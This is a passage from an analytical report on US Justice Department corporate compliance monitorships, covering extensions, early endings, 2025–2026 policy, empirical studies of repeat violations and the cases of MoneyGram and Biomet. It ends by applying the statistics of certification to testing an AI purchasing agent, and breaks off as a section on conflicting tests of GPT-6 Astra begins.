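Ericsson announced its one-year extension in December 2022, about three months before it agreed to plead guilty. Prosecutors had decided that Ericsson failed to investigate and disclose enough about its conduct in Iraq between 2011 and 2019, and Shearman treats this as the cause of the extension. Compliance Week reports that it was the second breach prosecutors had found. Ericsson welcomed the extension and instead described it as more time to implement its new compliance framework, test it thoroughly and embed it in all its markets.

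Both explanations may be true, but they have different implications for the standard. If the breach alone caused the extension, the program might have been ready for a certificate in June 2023, and the extra year resulted from how Ericsson had dealt with prosecutors. If the controls needed more testing, Ericsson's case resembles that of MTS. A company would prefer to talk about testing, because that sounds better to shareholders than a breach. The guilty plea that followed the breach suggests that prosecutors took it seriously.

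Deutsche Bank's extension had even less to do with the certificate. In January 2021 the bank signed a DPA over foreign corruption and commodities fraud (Willkie, *Deutsche Bank discloses extension of monitorship and terms of its DPA*, 2022). It promised to tell prosecutors about any future misconduct. The former head of sustainability at DWS, the bank's funds business, then claimed that DWS had overstated its use of sustainability criteria in choosing investments, which DWS denied. Prosecutors found that the bank had violated the DPA by reporting the allegations too late, and on February 28, 2022, the bank agreed to keep its monitor for another year, according to Reuters.

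Prosecutors objected to the delay in reporting the allegations, which had nothing to do with bribery, and didn't have to decide whether they were true. The delay is still relevant to the compliance program, because a program is supposed to get bad news from the people who hear it first to the people who must act on it. But the finding of "untimely reporting" doesn't establish whether the program failed to do this. Prosecutors may have heard late because nobody at DWS had passed the allegations on, which would mean the bank had a weak control, or because the bank's lawyers had them in good time and chose to wait, which would be a bad decision despite a working control.

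The dates of these cases also suggest that policy influenced them, since compliance programs at three large companies are unlikely to have worsened in the same week by chance. Deutsche Bank agreed to its extension on February 28, 2022, prosecutors wrote to MTS on March 1, and Ericsson gave details of its second breach on March 2. A few months earlier, Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, had announced closer scrutiny of companies with repeated violations. Reuters noted that breach findings had historically been rare but that the Department had issued several in recent months.

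### Extensions while investigators finish

Prosecutors sometimes extend a settlement because they are still investigating other conduct. In 2014 they extended their non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) with Barclays and UBS by a year each. Barclays said prosecutors would use the extra year only to decide whether its foreign exchange trading during the agreement had been a US crime. If the NPA had expired first, prosecutors might have lost the chance to treat such a crime as a breach.

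Standard Chartered's 2012 DPA, over payments for customers under US sanctions, was meant to run for two years but lasted more than eight. In December 2014 the bank announced a three-year extension so that investigators could determine whether it had committed further violations. The amended agreement also added a monitor. The monitorship ended on schedule in March 2019, according to Gibson Dunn. A month later the bank accepted another amended DPA over additional allegations, this time without a monitor, and the Department released the bank in May 2021.

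These extensions are almost no evidence of whether the monitor's standard is strict, because investigators would have needed the time even if the compliance programs had been excellent. An investigation that ends in a new settlement is relevant to whether a program works, but it is evidence about conduct.

### Which delays bear on the standard

A delay is evidence about the certificate only if the company couldn't yet have earned one. Two common reasons are that the company hasn't carried out the monitor's recommendations, and so hasn't implemented the program the monitor is supposed to certify, and that it carried them out too recently for the monitor to tell whether they work.

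MTS had both problems. Volkswagen had a milder version of the second, since the authorities gave it more time to test a large number of processes. Ericsson also belongs in this group if its own account is right. So two or three of the delays in the table bear directly on the standard, while most of the others came from breaches, possible new misconduct or unfinished investigations.

The two problems call for different remedies. When a company has ignored recommendations, prosecutors need to attach a penalty or a deadline to any extra year, because the company has already wasted the same chance. A company whose controls are merely new needs more time. At MTS, prosecutors needed some of both remedies, because the controls had to exist before anyone could watch them run.

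Even these delays don't show how effective a program had to be before the monitors would certify it. Prosecutors judged that parts of MTS's program were not effective, but they didn't write down what would count as effective or how long the monitor would have to test each part. Adams and Baker, the two monitors who disagreed about six failures in 200 payments, would both have wanted more time at MTS. The case shows that the standard excludes a program whose critical parts barely exist, but not that it can separate a mediocre program from a good one, which is harder and is what a buyer of a certificate would be paying for.

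### Monitorships that prosecutors ended early

In 2025 the Department's policy moved the other way. On May 12, the Criminal Division announced a plan for white-collar enforcement. Under the plan, two of its sections had to review all their existing agreements with companies and decide whether to end any early. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) lists the results that became public.

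| Company | What ended early | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ABB | DPA, by months | The company had met its obligations |
| Honeywell | DPA, by months | The company had met its obligations |
| Stericycle | DPA, by months | The company had met its obligations |
| Albemarle | NPA, by more than a year | The company had satisfied the terms |
| Glencore | Two monitorships | Prosecutors had "assessed the facts and circumstances" |

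Gibson Dunn describes only the cases of Glencore, a commodities company, as the end of monitorships, so readers should not count the list as six lost certificates. Glencore is also the only company for which the reported reason, that prosecutors relied on their "sole discretion", includes no judgment about the company.

An outsider could check Morford's two examples of a good reason to end a monitorship early, a closed business and a merger, but not "facts and circumstances". The published explanation for Glencore doesn't show whether prosecutors had good reasons, such as faster progress than expected, or just wanted fewer monitorships.

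An early end also removes evidence about the standard, because nobody learns whether the last review would have found serious faults or a very good program. In the second case, the company leaves without a certificate that it might have liked to show its customers.

A later press article, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026), reports a much larger number, from a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen. That count covers criminal investigations, lawsuits and earlier settlements of many kinds, so it can't be used as a count of monitorships.

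Newer settlements also have shorter initial terms. The 2025 plan says that terms should usually not exceed three years and that prosecutors should regularly consider ending them early. By Gibson Dunn's count, the average term was about 28 months in 2025, compared with 33 in 2024 and 32 in 2023. On Ericsson's timetable, the monitor would issue the second follow-up report in the 28th month.

### How many companies get a monitor

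Most companies that settle never face the question of certification. Gibson Dunn has counted independent monitors among DPAs and NPAs for some years:

| Period | Agreements | Agreements with an independent monitor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2014, total | 308 | 86 | 28% |
| 2014 alone | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| 2019 | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 2020 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| First half of 2021 | 18 | 1 | 6% |

The count for the whole period from 2000 includes examiners and similar outsiders, and the 2020 count includes any independent auditor, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the fall between 2019 and 2020 is large, and it happened well before the 2025 policies.

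For later years, Gibson Dunn instead gives the share of agreements that require any monitoring, whether by an outside monitor or through the company's own reports. That share was 25% in 2022, 23% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The rise in 2024 may not reflect greater use of outside monitors. In 2020 the combined share was 73%, the highest from 2019 to 2025, although prosecutors imposed only two monitors or auditors. Nearly all the monitoring that year was self-reporting.

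A company that reports on itself controls the evidence. Its work may be honest and careful, but no outsider can refuse to certify its compliance program.

### The rules of May 2025

Galeotti's May 2025 memorandum requires Criminal Division prosecutors to consider four factors before they impose a monitor. The first two are whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly affects US interests and whether a regulator already supervises the company well enough. The other two are how effective the compliance program and culture are at the time of the settlement and whether the company's controls are mature enough for it to test and update them itself.

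The last two questions are close to those a monitor answers at the end of a monitorship. Prosecutors now ask them at the beginning, and a company with good answers gets no monitor. This makes sense if the answers are reliable, because nobody gains from three years of inspections at a company whose program already works. But at that stage prosecutors have mostly the company's own evidence. Galeotti tells them to consider whether consultants and auditors the company hired voluntarily have made a monitor unnecessary, but prosecutors don't have the role in choosing those consultants that they have in choosing a monitor.

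The criteria also affect how to interpret any future record of delays. If prosecutors reserve monitors for companies with weak, untested programs, a larger share of monitored companies should need extra time, so extensions could rise after 2025 even if monitors were no stricter than before. Extensions could also fall because prosecutors were more willing to end cases early.

Galeotti's cost limits affect how thoroughly a monitor can test. Every settlement with a monitor must cap the hourly rate. The monitor submits a budget for the whole monitorship with the first work plan, including team size and expected hours, then submits a new estimate before each review. The Criminal Division must approve each estimate before the review begins and must agree in writing to any payment above it. Costs must be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime and the company's profits, size and risks. Prosecutors,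 the company and the monitor must meet at least twice a year, partly to prevent the monitor from doing too much.

There are good reasons for these limits. Companies had complained about cost for years, and a monitor who bills by the hour has an incentive to find more to do. But more work would help most in doubtful cases. For example, six failures in 200 payments were too many for Baker to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%. If the monitor checked another 300 payments and found 9 more failures, the rate would still be 3%, but a company with a true rate of 5% would have 15 or fewer failures in 500 only about 2% of the time, which would meet Baker's demand for 95% confidence.

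Testing those 300 payments would cost money, and a monitor who had already spent the budget would have to explain to prosecutors why the work was necessary to carry out the agreement. The prosecutors might well agree. But if the settlement set no sample size or failure rate, the monitor could not point to a rule requiring the tests, and the company could reasonably ask why 200 payments had been enough when the monitor wrote the plan.

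### Policy in 2026

In March 2026 the Department adopted its first policy on corporate crime for all its offices, apart from the Antitrust Division's leniency program. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche named the overuse of monitors as one of the problems the policy should solve when he announced it in December 2025, according to Mondaq.

Under the policy, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, as long as there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but narrowly misses the other conditions is a "near miss". It will generally get a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) of less than three years, a fine at least 50% below the bottom of the guideline range, and no monitor. For all other companies, prosecutors keep full discretion, including over whether to require a monitor.

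The near-miss group can include companies whose crimes were too serious or too widespread for prosecutors to drop the case, and companies that had broken the law before. Prosecutors would once have considered a monitor for many of them. To qualify, a company must still put an effective compliance program in place, but the Department no longer has an outsider test it. In Criminal Division cases, company leaders still certify the program.

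Chemerinsky and McCarthy (2026), writing four months after the March policy's release, read it as a signal that prosecutors should impose monitors only in limited circumstances. Four months is too early to count the results, because investigations take years and many of the settlements signed in 2026 would have come from investigations that began under older rules.

On October 1, 2026, the Department's Fraud Division issued Directive 26-12, on fraud against government programs, health care, tax revenue and trade. The National Law Review describes it as an aggressive approach that repeats the Department's core principles for companies, with rewards for those that report themselves. According to the same article, each of the Department's offices now publishes a policy for selecting monitors and uses a selection committee that includes an ethics official. A written memorandum must confirm that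 the proposed monitor has no conflict of interest.

One of these rules now requires settlements to explain why prosecutors did or did not impose a monitor. Researchers could eventually use those explanations to count how often prosecutors relied on a tested program, a regulator or a change of management. A similar statement at the end of each monitorship would be even more useful. Prosecutors could record in a paragraph whether and when the monitor certified the program, and whether anyone extended or shortened the term and why. This would not require publishing the monitor's report.

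### What a delay is worth

A delay shows rigor when someone has examined the program, found it inadequate and made the company improve it. MTS is a fairly good example. The delays at Deutsche Bank and Barclays don't show rigor, because neither depended on a finding that the program was inadequate. Monitors also earn more when their terms are longer, so even a delay for further testing could be motivated by fees.

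The final certificates are also hard to interpret. Monitors certified the programs at Ericsson, Volkswagen and MoneyGram after extensions, and at VEON roughly on schedule. If nearly every completed monitorship ends in certification, a skeptic will conclude that passing means little. Defenders can reply that companies keep working until they pass, which is the purpose of having a monitor.

An invented example shows why the pass rate can't settle this. Suppose 100 companies reach the end of their terms, and 70 have adequate programs. A lenient monitor certifies all 100, so 30 of the certificates are wrong. A strict monitor certifies 63 of the adequate programs and 6 of the inadequate ones. The other 31 companies, 24 of which have inadequate programs, get another year. In that year 20 of the 24 improve enough to pass, and the strict monitor, worn down, certifies the last 4 as well. Both monitors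 end up certifying all 100 companies, but the strict monitor issues 10 wrong certificates instead of 30.

| | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Companies certified on schedule | 100 | 69 |
| Companies certified in the end | 100 | 100 |
| Certified companies with inadequate programs | 30 | 10 |

Both monitors eventually certify every program, but the strict monitor's certificates are wrong a third as often. A reader who saw only the final certificates could not tell the two monitors apart. The number of programs certified on schedule would help if every delay were due to the state of the program. But prosecutors' reasons for delay are mixed, so the reader would also need to know what the monitor found at the first attempt and what the company changed afterward.

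For the same reason, a high pass rate is less worrying when the certifier can show failed first attempts. The documents on MTS come close to this, since prosecutors recorded that parts of the program weren't effective, but they include no public statement of what the monitor later tested and what the results were.

A certifier of AI agents could keep much better records. It would also need to, because a company that isn't ready has to wait months for another review, while the developer of the county's purchasing agent could resubmit it the next morning. Suppose the county will accept 6 or fewer illegal purchases in a random trial of 200. An agent whose true rate of illegal purchases is 5% has about a 12% chance of passing. If the developer runs five separate trials without changing anything, the chance of passing at least one is about 47%. The certificate should therefore list every attempt,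 including the failures, and the certifier should require a real change to the agent or its safeguards before testing it again.

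## What happened at companies after certification

A certificate that nearly every company eventually gets could still be useful if certified companies then broke the law less often than others. The best evidence is about monitoring rather than certification. Companies seem to break the law less often while they have a monitor, but the improvement shrinks, and perhaps disappears, after the monitor leaves.

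### Violations while a monitor is on site

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) compares companies that settled with a monitor to companies that settled without one. The sample is 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department signed with publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor, including 27 in FCPA cases, and 134 did not.

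The data on later misconduct come from Violation Tracker, a database that the nonprofit Good Jobs First compiles from penalties imposed by 47 federal agencies. It listed 8,820 violations by the companies in the sample from 2000 to 2019, an average of 46 per company and a median of 20. Most had little to do with the crimes that lead to monitorships. About 37% were violations of employment law, 25% of environmental law, and only 2% of the FCPA.

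The researchers then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at monitored companies with the change at unmonitored ones over the same stages of a case. For example, both groups might start with 4 violations a year. During the settlement, the monitored companies fall to 3.6 and the unmonitored ones rise to 4.5. The monitored companies then have 20% fewer violations than if they had followed the other group. The calculation assumes that violations would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups, and Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups before the settlements.

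Monitored companies committed an estimated 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was on site. The range comes from nine versions of the calculation, each accounting for different terms in the settlements. The uncertainty within each version is wider. In the simplest one, the estimated fall was about 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 37%.

Gallo and colleagues translate the 18% to 25% fall in violations into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which seems too high. They apply the percentages to the average of 46 violations per company, but that average covers twenty years, and the average monitorship lasted 31 months. At a steady rate, a company would commit about six violations in 31 months, so a fall of 18% to 25% would mean one or two fewer.

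Prosecutors don't choose monitored companies at random, so the researchers repeated the comparison with companies that resembled each other more closely.

| Comparison | Fewer violations with a monitor on site | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the sample | 18% to 25% | No significant difference |
| Companies matched on size, penalty, disclosure and board | 23% to 25% | No significant difference |
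| Unmonitored companies reweighted to resemble monitored ones | 25% to 32% | No significant difference |
| Companies whose settlements had similar compliance terms | 18% to 19% | No significant difference |

The results in the last row are weaker than the others and are statistically significant only at the 10% level. But that comparison is useful because it is between companies that had to make certain reforms under a monitor and companies that had to make much the same reforms without one. The difference between them is therefore closer to the effect of the monitor than to the effect of the settlement.

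Another possible explanation is that agencies are more lenient toward a company that already has a monitor. To test this, Gallo and colleagues looked at companies that the Environmental Protection Agency inspects and found no drop in inspections during monitorships. This is some evidence against leniency at that agency, although its inspectors could still have been slower to impose penalties.

### After the monitor leaves

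The study is too small to show whether the benefit lasted once the monitor had gone, although according to its abstract, companies "revert to previous levels of violations". In the simplest calculation, monitored companies still had about 9% fewer violations than expected after the settlement ended, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% fewer to 12% more. The benefit may have disappeared, or a third or more of it may have lasted.

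Gallo and colleagues think that monitors change how people in a company behave without changing what they value. To measure this, they used executives' answers to investors' questions on calls, which are less rehearsed than prepared remarks. A computer model built a list of words related to ethics and compliance and scored how often executives used them. While a monitor was on site, the score rose by 24% to 28% relative to unmonitored companies. The researchers think that monitors reduce violations by improving norms around ethics and compliance, and that companies relapse if the new habits haven't become established.

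The first half of this explanation has some support, but the second half has less because the score did not clearly fall after the monitors left. The estimated improvement was 0.26 or 0.31 during the monitorship and 0.27 or 0.34 afterward, depending on which calls the researchers included. The later estimates were less precise and no longer statistically significant. The score also measures talk about ethics on investor calls, which is only indirect evidence of how employees such as sales managers in other countries behave.

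In the study, norms improved more durably when the monitor had done the job before and when the monitorship was longer. Only about a quarter of the monitors had previous experience, while 72% were former prosecutors. Companies with monitors also produced fewer patents, and the decline continued after the monitorship. This decline might be one reason managers relax their commitment to compliance once they are free to.

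### Monitors and certificates

Gallo and colleagues measured the effect of having a monitor, but their data don't distinguish companies whose monitor certified the program on time from companies whose monitor refused to certify it.

The researchers also counted violations that most certificates don't cover. A monitor who certifies an anti-bribery program doesn't certify compliance with the laws on overtime pay or wastewater, and these two areas of law account for most of the violations in the sample. Surprisingly, this may not have affected the result much, since the findings were substantively unchanged when the researchers left out violations of the same type as the original crime. A monitor appointed over bribery apparently had some effect on compliance with other laws. That is easier to explain if monitors change a company's general habits than if the benefit comes only from the controls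 they review and certify.

Researchers would have to compare certified companies with uncertified ones to find out what a certificate predicts. Gallo and colleagues did not make that comparison, which would require knowing which monitors refused to certify, when, and why. Monitors' reports are mostly confidential. Tomy thinks the findings show a need for more transparency about monitors, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where she teaches. A public list of certificates and refusals would be enough to start the comparison.

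### Settlements and repeat offenders

Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compared how listed companies fared after settling federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018, either through deferred or non-prosecution agreements or by pleading guilty. Companies with agreements were less likely to face another criminal prosecution or an SEC accounting case, but more likely to violate federal, state and local regulations. Among companies that had settled over financial crimes, those that pleaded guilty were more likely to report weak internal controls later.

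An agreement can differ from a guilty plea by including a monitor, required reforms and continuing supervision, and by avoiding a conviction. So Shirley's results can't isolate the monitor's effect, let alone the certificate's. Prosecutors also decide both which companies to offer agreements and which to charge again, and they may be reluctant to prosecute companies they trusted with an agreement.

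Shirley cites Files and colleagues (2022), who found that auditors charged monitored companies lower fees and that the companies' financial reports became more credible. This is evidence that outsiders with money at stake value monitors. Auditors can check the accounts for themselves, though, and the accounts may have become more reliable even if the monitor did not reduce bribery.

*Meeting (and Not Breaching) DOJ And SEC Corporate Settlement Agreements*, by Frank, Greenman and colleagues, cites a 2022 speech by Lisa Monaco for the Justice Department's estimate that between 10% and 20% of large corporate criminal resolutions have involved repeat offenders. This is a share of resolutions, so the share of companies that offend again could be lower. Suppose 95 companies settle once each and 5 companies settle four times each. Of the 115 settlements, 15 (13%) are with a company that has settled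 before, but only 5% of the companies offended again.

*Soft on Corporate Crime*, a 2019 report by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors prosecuting companies, names 38 companies that faced a new federal criminal case after an agreement. Together they had signed 78 of the 535 agreements the Department had made since 1992, or 15%. That share includes each company's first agreement, so it can't be used to check Monaco's estimate.

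Twelve of the 38 companies faced a new case before an earlier agreement had expired, and nine more did within a year and a half of its end. In some of these cases, the alleged crimes took place during the earlier agreement, while the company was supposed to be reforming. According to Public Citizen, prosecutors did not treat any of the 21 as a breach.

Company size explains some of this repetition. All but two of the 38 companies have appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies, and half are banks or other financial companies. A bank with 200,000 employees has many more chances to commit a crime than a manufacturer with 2,000, even if the bank has a better compliance program. A fair comparison would adjust for size. Public Citizen's count also includes companies that never had a monitor and doesn't record which companies a monitor had certified.

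The Department could have collected this information long ago. GAO urged it to measure whether its agreements worked. A year later, the Department produced its first annual report, which listed how many agreements had ended successfully and how many unsuccessfully in fiscal year 2010. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented.

Those figures cover only whether companies carried out the terms of their agreements. A company can complete an agreement successfully and pay a bribe soon afterward. To find out what a certificate predicts, researchers need to count repeat crimes and keep counting after the monitor leaves.

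### MoneyGram

MoneyGram's anti-fraud controls failed while it had a monitor. In November 2018, six years after the original settlement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that the company had broken its earlier promises. Between April 2015 and October 2016, it had processed at least $125 million in transfers connected with fraud, partly because its system for blocking known swindlers wasn't working properly. Prosecutors also said MoneyGram had not adequately disclosed the weaknesses to them. The company agreed to forfeit $125 million, accept stricter requirements and extend its deferred prosecution agreement to May 2021.

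A monitor's presence was therefore not enough to keep the program working. The monitor had to consider certification every year, so the monitor's conclusions in 2015 and 2016 would be better evidence about the standard than the final certificate. A refusal to certify in those years would suggest that a monitor applying the standard can detect a failing control, while a certificate would suggest that a monitor can miss even a failure that lets through $125 million.

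The monitor certified the program in April 2021, and regulators brought two actions soon afterward. The conduct behind those actions mostly predated the certificate, and it concerned other laws, so the actions are weak evidence against the certificate.

| Event | Date of the action | Date of the conduct | Did the certificate cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the DPA | November 2018 | April 2015 to October 2016 | The subject was covered, but the final certificate came later |
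| Settlement over US sanctions | April 2021 | March 2013 to June 2020 | No |
| Lawsuit by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and New York's attorney general | April 2022 | Several years, beginning before the certificate | No |

The sanctions case involved transfers for people in US federal prisons who were on the government's sanctions list. In the 2022 lawsuit, the authorities accused MoneyGram of giving customers inaccurate information about when their money would arrive and of mishandling complaints about errors. Neither case shows that the anti-fraud program failed after April 2021.

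MoneyGram's problems with sanctions and customer complaints reflect on the company more generally. If monitors change habits throughout a company, as Gallo and colleagues suggest, more than eight years under a settlement should have made MoneyGram more careful in these areas too. But the sanctions violations continued until less than a year before the certificate.

### Biomet

A monitor's refusal to certify a compliance program rarely becomes public, but it did at Biomet, an Indiana maker of orthopedic and dental implants. In March 2012 the company signed a deferred prosecution agreement over bribes in Argentina, Brazil and China between 2000 and 2008. It paid a $17.3 million fine and accepted a monitor for 18 months.

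Bribery continued at Biomet, according to the Department of Justice's *Zimmer Biomet Holdings Inc. Agrees to Pay $17.4 Million*. The company kept using a distributor in Brazil that it knew had bribed officials on its behalf. Its Mexican subsidiary paid customs officials, through brokers and their sub-agents, to let in dental implants that lacked the proper registration or labels. Employees and executives knew of warning signs, but Biomet didn't require proper background checks, contracts or paperwork for the payments.

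In 2015 the monitor's term was extended by a year because of the bribery and because Biomet's compliance program did not meet the agreement's requirements. At the end of that year, the monitor was still "unable to certify" the program. On June 6, 2016, prosecutors told the court that Biomet had breached its agreement (Pierson, 2016, *Zimmer Biomet breached deferred prosecution deal, U.S. says*, Reuters). They cited the conduct in Brazil and Mexico, which the company had disclosed in 2014, and the company's failure to maintain a compliance program.

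Zimmer Holdings bought Biomet in June 2015 and became Zimmer Biomet. In January 2017 the combined company accepted a second DPA, a $17.4 million criminal penalty and a new monitor for three years, and a subsidiary agreed to plead guilty. The company also reached a parallel settlement over what the SEC's *Biomet Charged With Repeating FCPA Violations* (2017) calls repeat violations, bringing the total to more than $30 million.

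Zimmer Biomet pointed out that the conduct had taken place years before the acquisition. That is a fair defense of the new owner's record on bribery, but a weaker defense of its compliance program, because the monitor's extra year ended after the acquisition and the monitor still didn't certify the program.

Biomet is the clearest evidence that the standard can exclude a bad program. The monitor withheld the certificate, and prosecutors cited the state of the program as one of their grounds for declaring a breach. But the case was easy, because the company had disclosed the new misconduct in 2014, long before the monitor had to decide. Adams and Baker, who disagreed about six missing approvals in 200 payments, would probably both have refused to certify Biomet. The monitor's refusal therefore doesn't show that a monitor can recognize a bad program when nobody has found a bribe.

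Unlike the first monitor, the second certified on July 17, 2020, that Zimmer Biomet's compliance program was reasonably designed to prevent and detect FCPA violations and was functioning effectively, according to Willkie's *US orthopedic device maker announces imminent end of DPA* (2020). Prosecutors told the court in February 2021 that the company had "fully met its obligations", and the judge dismissed the case four days later, according to Willkie's *Zimmer Biomet DPA ends* (2021).

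Zimmer Biomet is perhaps the best candidate for a success among the companies discussed here, and its certificate deserves more trust than most. An earlier monitor had refused to certify the program, and the company had to spend three more years earning the certificate. The monitor who granted it also certified that the program was working, which MoneyGram's monitor didn't have to do.

### How long to wait for a clean record

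A dismissal shows that prosecutors were satisfied with a company's conduct during its agreement, but not that the company has stayed clean since. Bribery can take years to come to light, so the absence of a new case is weak evidence until a long time has passed. Biomet settled in 2012 over bribes that began in 2000. If someone at a certified company paid a bribe in 2021 and the settlement took as long, the public would learn of it in 2033. Ericsson's monitorship ended only in 2024, so its record since then is much too short to count for or against the certificate.

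The delay also affects the study by Gallo and colleagues. Violation Tracker lists penalties, and an agency may investigate for years before it imposes one. Some violations recorded during a monitor's term must therefore have happened before the monitor arrived, and some that happened during the term will be recorded after the monitor has left. This makes it harder to link the fall in violations to what the monitor was doing at the time.

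A monitor can also make a company's record look worse by finding more of its violations. Suppose a company commits 10 violations a year and 30% are discovered, so its record shows 3. With a monitor, it commits only 6, but 60% are discovered, so its record shows an average of 3.6. After the monitor leaves, the company goes back to committing 10 violations, 30% are discovered, and its record shows 3 again. The record therefore looks worst during the monitorship, when the company committed the fewest violations.

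Gallo and colleagues found 18% to 25% fewer recorded violations during monitorships. If monitors brought more violations to light, the real improvement was larger, and the relapse afterward may also have been larger than it looked. If agencies held back on enforcement while a monitor was in place, the real improvement was smaller, and the relapse may have been smaller too.

Monitored companies also differ from unmonitored ones because prosecutors impose monitors where they expect trouble. In the study, 78% of the settlements with monitors also required changes to the board, compared with 40% of those without. Monitored companies paid larger penalties and had fewer independent directors. Companies that had disclosed their own wrongdoing were about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor than otherwise similar companies that had not. Because monitored companies may have had more problems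 to begin with, a simple comparison of later records could make monitors look harmful.

The researchers' matching removes some of this difference, but only for characteristics they could measure. They argue that unmeasured differences would have to be at least twice as influential as the measured ones to explain away the result. They also point out that the choice of a monitor depends partly on the administration in office and the prosecutors handling the case, not just on the company. This helps the comparison because two similar companies may be treated differently for reasons that have little to do with their future conduct.

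Comparing companies that earn a certificate with those that fail would probably be biased in favor of the certified ones. They presumably had better programs or more committed managers to begin with, so they should have better records afterward even if certification changed nothing. This would be a serious problem for a prosecutor deciding whether monitorships are worth their cost, because the prosecutor needs to know what the monitor caused. It matters less to a customer choosing a supplier, who only wants to know whether certified companies behave better, not why.

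### How much a certificate should change a reader's mind

A customer may learn little from a certificate, even if monitors are fairly good at recognizing sound compliance programs. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 companies reach the end of a monitorship and 70% of them have sound programs. Monitors certify 95% of the sound programs and 70% of the unsound ones.

| | Sound program | Unsound program | Total |
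|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 665 | 210 | 875 |
| Not certified | 35 | 90 | 125 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 certified companies, 665 (76%) have sound programs. A customer who knew only that a company had finished a monitorship should have been 70% confident in its program, so the certificate adds six percentage points. The monitors certify nearly every sound program, but they also certify most of the unsound ones, so certification does little to distinguish between them.

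A refusal is much more informative than a certification. Only 35 of the 125 uncertified companies have sound programs, so a customer who learns of a refusal should lower their confidence that the company's program is sound from 70% to 28%. But refusals are usually secret, so the public mostly sees the less informative outcome.

Certification changes predictions about conduct even less. Suppose a company with a sound program has a 10% chance of a serious violation in the next five years, and a company with an unsound program has a 40% chance. The average risk for all 1,000 companies is then 19%, compared with about 17% for a certified company and about 32% for an uncertified one. A bank could justify only a very small interest rate discount for certified companies.

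With these numbers, the difference would also be hard to detect in real data. Of 59 monitorships, the number in the study by Gallo and colleagues, about 52 would end in certification and 7 would not. On average, about nine of the certified companies and two of the others would commit a serious violation within five years. But even if the uncertified companies were no worse than the certified ones, two or more of the seven would do so about a third of the time. Even with every monitor's report and perfect knowledge of later crimes, researchers might still be unable to tell whether certification predicted anything.

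The 70% and 95% are invented, and nobody knows the real rates. Biomet shows that monitors sometimes refuse to certify an unsound program, but one refusal can't establish how often they do. If monitors were stricter and certified only 20% of unsound programs, a certificate would raise confidence that a program is sound from 70% to 92%. If they also turned away 15% of sound programs, the figure would be 91%.

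Certifying more of the sound programs would hardly help. If monitors passed every sound program but still passed 70% of the unsound ones, confidence that a certified program is sound would rise only to 77%. For a certificate to be informative, whether it covers a company or the county's purchasing agent, the certifier has to find unsound programs, refuse to certify them, and be able to show how often it does so.

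## What testing can show about an AI agent's future conduct

A certifier can rerun the same purchase thousands of times, so testing should reveal far more about the county's purchasing agent than a monitor learns about a company. How much more depends on the number of trials and whether the agent behaves the same way at work as in the trials.

### The limit after a clean run

Suppose the certifier runs n simulated purchases and finds no violation. If the agent breaks the law in a fraction p of purchases, and the trials are independent, the chance that any one trial is clean is 1 − p. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks quickly as p rises. The certifier can rule out any p so high that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves:

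(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a violation, the certifier can be 95% confident that the agent's true violation rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The probability that the agent's rate is below that limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how common lawful agents were before the test. Similarly, the value of a monitor's certificate depends on how many companies had sound programs to begin with.

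| Clean trials | Highest rate the certifier can't rule out | Violations in a million purchases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 clean trials, the agent could still break the law in 0.1% of purchases. At that rate, a county that makes 10,000 purchases a year would have about 10 violations, and a hundred such counties would have about 1,000. That many violations might be tolerable if they were missing price quotes, but not if they were bribes. To exclude a rate above one in a million, the certifier would need about 3 million clean trials.

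A single violation raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the certifier would need roughly 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same limit of 0.1%.

Monitors could use this formula too. If Adams and Baker had found no failures among their 200 payments, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than 150 of the company's 10,000 payments lacked approval.

At a hypothetical 50 cents each, three million simulated trials would cost $1.5 million. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each result would need 250,000 hours, so software would have to do nearly all the checking. If the software misses half of all violations, a run with no detected violations supports an upper limit on the violation rate of 6/n rather than 3/n. If it wrongly flags one lawful purchase in a thousand, lawyers would have about 3,000 false alarms to read.

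### Repeated and related trials

The formula assumes that trials are independent, and repetitions of one scenario may not be. Suppose the certifier writes 30 snowstorm scenarios and runs each 100 times. If the agent's conduct depends mostly on the scenario, the repetitions add little information, and the test is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. The limit is then closer to 3/30, so the agent could handle as many as one situation in ten illegally. A certificate that gave only the total of 3,000 trials would make the evidence look about a hundred times stronger than it was.

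Violations can also come in clusters once the agent is in use. Thousands of employees rarely start taking bribes on the same day, but every copy of an agent has the same underlying model, so the same trigger may affect all of them. An average rate of 0.1% could mean one violation in every thousand purchases, or two years without a violation and then thousands in a day because a large supplier changed the layout of its invoices. Tests can't reveal this risk if they never include the trigger.

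### Conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra

A limit calculated from trials applies only to the kinds of situations those trials covered. Two tests of the same model in 2026 show how much this matters.

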